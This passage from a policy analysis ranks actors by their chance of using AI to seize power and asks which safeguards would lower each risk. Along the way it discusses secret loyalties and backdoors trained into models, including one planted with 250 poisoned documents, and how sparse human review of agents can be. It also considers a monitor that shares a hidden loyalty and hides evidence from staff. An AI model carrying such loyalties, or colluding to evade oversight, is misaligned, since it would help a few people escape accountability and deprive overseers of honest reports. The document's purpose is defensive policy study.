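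The numbers for the lab leaders are probably too high, because A's 0.9 for means assumes a company with a commanding lead, and five companies cannot all have one. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that one of the five pulls far ahead, and each is equally likely to do so. Each leader's means are then 0.18, and the total for the class is 0.027, the same as for a single A. The 13% total would be closer to right if a company could seize power without being ahead of its rivals, which Davidson doubted.

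B's 6% is probably too low, because an elected post can change hands several times in ten years. Three successive holders with the same lasting opportunity would have a combined 13% chance, the same as the five lab leaders if the leaders' chances are independent.

The count of ten officers is a guess. If only three commanders controlled enough autonomous weapons to act alone, the officers' combined chance would fall from 15% to under 5%. If all ten depended on the same crisis, which has a 0.4 chance of arising, the combined chance would fall only to about 13%.

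Past coup rates are a rough check on the officers' 15%. In the quarter of Belkin and Schofer's data with the lowest structural risk, 0.4% of country-years had a successful or failed coup, which comes to about 4% over ten years. Either AI would have to make officers in a stable democracy nearly four times as dangerous as they have been, or at least one of their scores is too high.

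## Testing the ranking and deciding which factor to reduce

The officers' 15% is easy to doubt because it can be compared with past coups, but most of the other scores have no such check. Before an oversight body moves staff or writes rules based on a ranking, it needs to know how wrong the scores could be without changing the order. Testing should start with motive, the score analysts know least about.

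### One average, two very different people

The lab leader's (A's) motive score of 0.1 can be an average that includes a small chance of a much stronger motive, as it was for the analyst who was 90% sure that A was harmless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A has been waiting for the right moment, with a motive of 0.9, and a 90% chance that A has barely thought about seizing power, with a motive of 0.011. The average motive is still 0.10 and the product of the three factors is still 0.027, but an analyst who entered only the likelier motive would get a product of 0.003 and understate the risk ninefold.

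A veto is therefore safe only if the near-zero motive is an average over every picture of the actor that the analyst takes seriously. For A's average to be as low as 0.011, the analyst would have to put the chance that A is waiting at no more than about 1%, even if A's motive in the other picture were exactly zero. Few analysts will know a chief executive well enough to justify an estimate that low.

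Evidence showing which of the two pictures is right would move A's product to either 0.243 or 0.003, and 0.243 is four times the score of the political executive (B). So A can rank below B and still be the better subject for an investigation. FAS suggests asking, of any AI policy proposal, what evidence would support or challenge it and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course. Evidence about motive may well arrive too late, since the clearest evidence of a willingness to seize power is an attempt.

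The two pictures probably differ in more than motive. Someone who had been waiting would also have been preparing, perhaps by choosing compliant directors or making sure nobody kept full records of how the company trained its models. Suppose A's opportunity is 0.9 if A has been waiting and 0.233 if not, so that its average is still 0.30.

| | Chance | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Product | Chance × product |
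|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has been waiting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| A has barely thought about it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.233 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Average or total | | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | | 0.075 |

A's average scores are unchanged, but the expected product is now 0.075, above B's 0.060. The average of the product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance of motive and opportunity is about 0.053, so the expected product is 0.9 × (0.030 + 0.053), or 0.075.

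This arises because the analyst doesn't know who holds the post, and that unknown fact affects two of the scores. A's power need not have changed A's character, as it does in the argument that great means create motive.

The correlation could also be negative. If an ambitious executive tends to alarm colleagues, A's opportunity might be 0.1 in the dangerous case and 0.322 in the harmless one. The average is still 0.30, but the expected product falls to 0.011.

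The analyst should also allow for correlation between B's motive and opportunity. If B has a 30% chance of scoring 0.9 on both, and a 70% chance of scoring 0.043 on motive and 0.186 on opportunity, its averages are still 0.3 and 0.4, but its expected product rises to 0.124 and B leads again. Correlation puts A ahead only if it is stronger for A than for B. That is possible, because a president can prepare largely in public, where the analyst can already take the preparation into account.

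Averaging the three factors captures none of this. A's score is 0.433 with or without the correlation, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms.

### How far errors spread

Multiplying also magnifies errors in the scores. If each of A's three scores is 20% too high, the product is 73% too high (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), while the average is only 20% too high. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on every score. A's average is then typically off by 0.029, about 7% of its value, and A's product by 0.0145, more than half its value.

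For a ranking, getting the order right matters more than getting the size of the scores right. The averages of A and B differ by 0.033, and errors of this size would put them in the wrong order about 21% of the time. Their products are further apart relative to the errors, and would be in the wrong order about 5% of the time. Averaging makes the scores steadier partly by squeezing them all into the same narrow range.

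An error of 0.05 is also optimistic for motive. A proper test has to allow for much larger errors in motive scores, and for disagreement about the rule for combining the three factors.

### Changing the scores, weights and exponent together

People who rank countries have the same problem, since readers often doubt that a country would keep its place under a different formula. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two checks. Uncertainty analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together many times and records how the ranking changes. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which inputs caused the changes.

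We can run the same checks on the four actors in the table (lab leader, political executive, autocrat and officer). Each actor's motive takes three values, which are its score in the table and the scores we get by dividing or multiplying its odds by three. A's motive is then about 0.04, 0.1 or 0.25, and B's is 0.125, 0.3 or 0.56. The exponent of the power mean is 0 (which ranks actors as the product does), 0.5 or 1 (the ordinary average). The three factors count equally, or any one of them counts double. This gives 108 combinations for each pair of actors.

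| Who comes out ahead | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat ahead of each of the others | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lab leader ahead of political executive | 25% | 44% | 65% | 45% |
| Lab leader ahead of officer | 67% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| Political executive ahead of officer | 83% | 67% | 33% | 61% |

The autocrat ranks first in every test. The other three could come in almost any order, and the lab leader's 45% chance of ranking above the political executive is close to even. The exponent strongly affects the order of that pair but barely affects the order of the lab leader and the officer, because both have high means and a weak motive, so their scores rise or fall together when the rule changes.

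The sensitivity analysis compares the lab leader (A) with the political executive (B), holding one input fixed at a time. A leads in 75% of combinations when B's motive is at its lowest value and in 14% when it is at its highest. Raising A's own motive from lowest to highest increases the share of combinations A leads from 25% to 69%. Raising the exponent from 0 to 1 increases that share from 25% to 65%, and changing the weights moves it between 30% and 74%. Learning more about B's motive would therefore help settle the order more than agreeing on an exponent would.

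Analysts usually summarise this as a main effect, the share of the variation in the result that would disappear on average if they knew one input exactly. The main effect is about 25% for B's motive, 14% for A's motive, 13% for the weights and 11% for the exponent. The other 37% comes from interactions between inputs. *Robustness Assessment for Composite Indicators* (Huergo and Saisana, 2006) uses a second measure, the total effect, to capture these interactions.

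They also show a useful way to report the results. In one of their rankings, France would stay sixth or better if it had 7,200 PhD students, a figure they had to estimate, regardless of the weights, the formula, the set of indicators or the other estimates. Similarly, if A's motive here is 0.04 or less, B stays ahead at an exponent of zero, whichever weights the analyst uses and wherever B's motive falls in its range. A committee could act on a statement like that because its members would know what evidence could overturn it.

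The test should include only formulas that suit the purpose of the ranking. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the manual for a software package that builds composite indicators, gives this advice for indexes in general. Its example is replacing scores with ranks, which deals well with outliers but hides exceptional performers. In a ranking of power-seekers, that would hide whether a company is slightly or far ahead on AI, so the test should not use ranks.

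The same advice applies to the exponent. If the event is a deliberate seizure and the scores are probabilities, the chain rule allows only an exponent of zero and equal weights. That leaves nine combinations for each pair. The lab leader ranks above the political executive in three of them and above the officer in six, while the political executive ranks above the officer in eight. Including the average in the test shows what happens if someone scored the wrong kind of event, but its result shouldn't count as evidence for ranking the lab leader higher.

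The same chapter points out that even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because nobody can vary everything. The 108 combinations, for example, kept means and opportunity fixed and treated every actor's motive as unrelated to anything else. Luzzati (2015) ranks EU countries by sustainability in *A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings* and is still fairly optimistic that people can use such rankings safely if they build them through uncertainty analysis from the start. Built that way, the ranking of power-seekers would have one actor firmly in first place and three below it in no settled order.

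### Which factor to cut

Uncertainty about the ranking matters less for choosing safeguards, because the same measure may help against several actors. The table shows how each product changes when means or opportunity falls by 0.1.

| | Product now | After cutting means by 0.1 | After cutting opportunity by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader (A) | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Political executive (B) | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
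| Ruler of an established autocracy | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Senior military officer | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Cutting the lab leader's opportunity score by 0.1 removes a third of the product, while cutting means by the same amount removes only a ninth. For the autocrat, cutting means has the larger effect because it is the autocrat's lowest score. Under the product rule, a cut of a fixed size lowers the score most when it is made to the smallest factor. Under the simple average, a cut of 0.1 to any factor lowers the score by 0.033, so the average doesn't help in choosing which factor to reduce first.

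By that logic, A's motive is the best target, but nobody knows how to lower a chief executive's willingness by 0.1 or how to tell whether it has worked. Singer's old question of whether to reduce arms or tensions first has much the same answer here, which is to start with arms because they are easier to count.

Reducing A's means by 0.1 may also be harder than it looks. Davidson suggested that control of a tenth of a country's military AI could be enough for a coup. If so, a regulator could take away half of A's capabilities and barely change the chance that A still has enough to stage one.

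Reducing opportunity may also reduce motive, if leaders think of seizing power only when they see a clear opening. Forethought imagines a leader who first considers a coup when a superintelligent model, trained only to be helpful, points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's goals, and then drafts a plan that leaves room for denial. Without access to that model, the leader might never consider a coup. If better safeguards cut A's opportunity from 0.3 to 0.2 and its motive from 0.1 to 0.07, the product falls to 0.0126, less than half its original value. Forethought gives no data for its view that safeguards might prevent most attempts this way, even if a determined person could remove them.

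### What the proposed safeguards would lower

Forethought's proposals fall into three groups: rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways of giving more people the power to object. Sorting the proposals by the factor they reduce shows which actor each would restrain.

| Safeguard | Factor it mainly lowers | Whose score it changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing models for secret loyalties | Opportunity | Lab leader |
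| Dividing model training among separate teams and logging their work | Opportunity | Lab leader, insiders |
| Training AI to refuse to help with a coup | Means | Political executive, officer |
| Limiting how much military AI one person commands | Means | Political executive, officer |
| Buying military AI from several developers | Means | Lab leader |
| Reporting capabilities and computing use to outsiders | Opportunity | Lab leader |
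| Sharing the strongest models with auditors and legislators | Opportunity | Lab leader, political executive |

The sorting is rough. For example, refusal training restrains a president who buys the model more than it restrains the company that trained it, because the company could train the refusals out. None of the measures directly reduces motive.

How much an audit lowers A's opportunity depends on what the auditors can access. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues that Forethought cites, auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models that go undetected when auditors can only question the model. It also describes a deployed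 frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Suppose A's whole plan rests on a hidden loyalty. An audit with full access that catches half of such plans would cut A's opportunity to 0.15 and its product to 0.0135. An outside-only audit that catches one in ten would reduce the product only to 0.0243. A checklist that records both as "audits" would hide most of this difference.

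Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are more hopeful than their examples might suggest. A secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, so auditors can look for signs of favour towards a few plausible people, which they can't do with a model that has unpredictable goals of its own. Banerjee and Aarne also think that current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme for someone without a trigger, though future models may have both. Hiding a simpler backdoor is already easy. They cite Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to plant one in models of very different sizes.

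Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of defence: securing the computers that train the model, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will fix that. The layers affect the ranking in different ways. Auditors may never be certain about a model, but monitoring tries to block the harmful act itself, so it lowers A's opportunity even if the loyalty has already got past the other layers.

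People at frontier AI companies are reading less and less of what AI does there. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) find that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of the companies' internal AI agents. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues are worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but so little review would also help an executive who was plotting to seize power. The monitors choose what the staff see, so a monitor that shared the agents' hidden loyalty to that executive could leave out the evidence.

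In their account, senior people, including chief executives, still make the final decisions about releases and other high-stakes steps. If automation replaces the researchers and reviewers before it reaches the top, the chief executive will be one of the last people in the process, with few colleagues left who could refuse to cooperate. A score of 0.3 for A's opportunity would then be out of date.

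The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, would lower A's opportunity only if the auditors looked beyond the risks its controls cover and the board committee was prepared to confront the person who runs the company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as internal controls, a team that checks them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and enforces repairs. The controls track cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. They are not aimed at a loyalty planted on a chief executive's orders, which is an intended behaviour. The accord also has no formal enforcement.

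Almost all of this concerns the lab leader, who has only the third-highest product. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why a head of government is harder to restrain. Companies often sign contracts that forbid them to keep the government's data, so they can't search the records later for signs of a plot, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do it instead.

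Forethought had earlier counted on contracts as one safeguard, arguing that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that argument, because a government that dislikes the terms can switch to another supplier. Contracts would limit B's means only if every capable company insisted on similar terms.

### Where the means go

Reducing one actor's means can increase another's. Suppose a government worried about A merges the leading companies into a single national project, which B controls. A's means might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, cutting its product from 0.027 to 0.006. But if B's means rise from 0.5 to 0.9, its product rises from 0.060 to 0.108. The sum of the two products, which is roughly the chance that one of them succeeds, then rises from 0.087 to 0.114.

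Forethought gives reasons to expect that a single project would make a coup more likely. The project would know far more than anybody else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so outsiders couldn't check its work. With no competitors, it would have less reason to let others use its best systems, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. But centralising could also ease the race between companies, leave more room for safety work and make the models harder for foreign states to steal, which might justify the added risk.

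Sharing the strongest models spreads the means of seizing power instead of moving them to someone else, and Forethought would share each capability differently. Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but few people should have access to it. People who defend critical systems should get hacking tools before anyone else. Employees and auditors should have the systems that do AI research, so that they can detect any secret loyalties someone builds into a model. Almost everybody should have access to strategic advice from AI, and when full publication is too dangerous, it should still go to opposition parties and foreign governments. Forethought would not make weapons development capabilities public, because every recipient gains some means of seizing power.

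Suppose such sharing raises B's means from 0.5 to 0.6 but helps legislators and auditors enough to cut B's opportunity from 0.4 to 0.25 and A's from 0.3 to 0.2. B's product falls to 0.045 and A's to 0.018, for a total of 0.063. However, if the company chooses the recipients, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models, it can leave out the people most likely to object.

If a government centralises anyway, Forethought wants courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee the project. It also wants several organisations to hold licences to sell the project's models, and the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders. All of these measures would lower B's opportunity. In the merger example, they would have to lower it from 0.4 to 0.3 just to return the combined risk to its pre-merger level.
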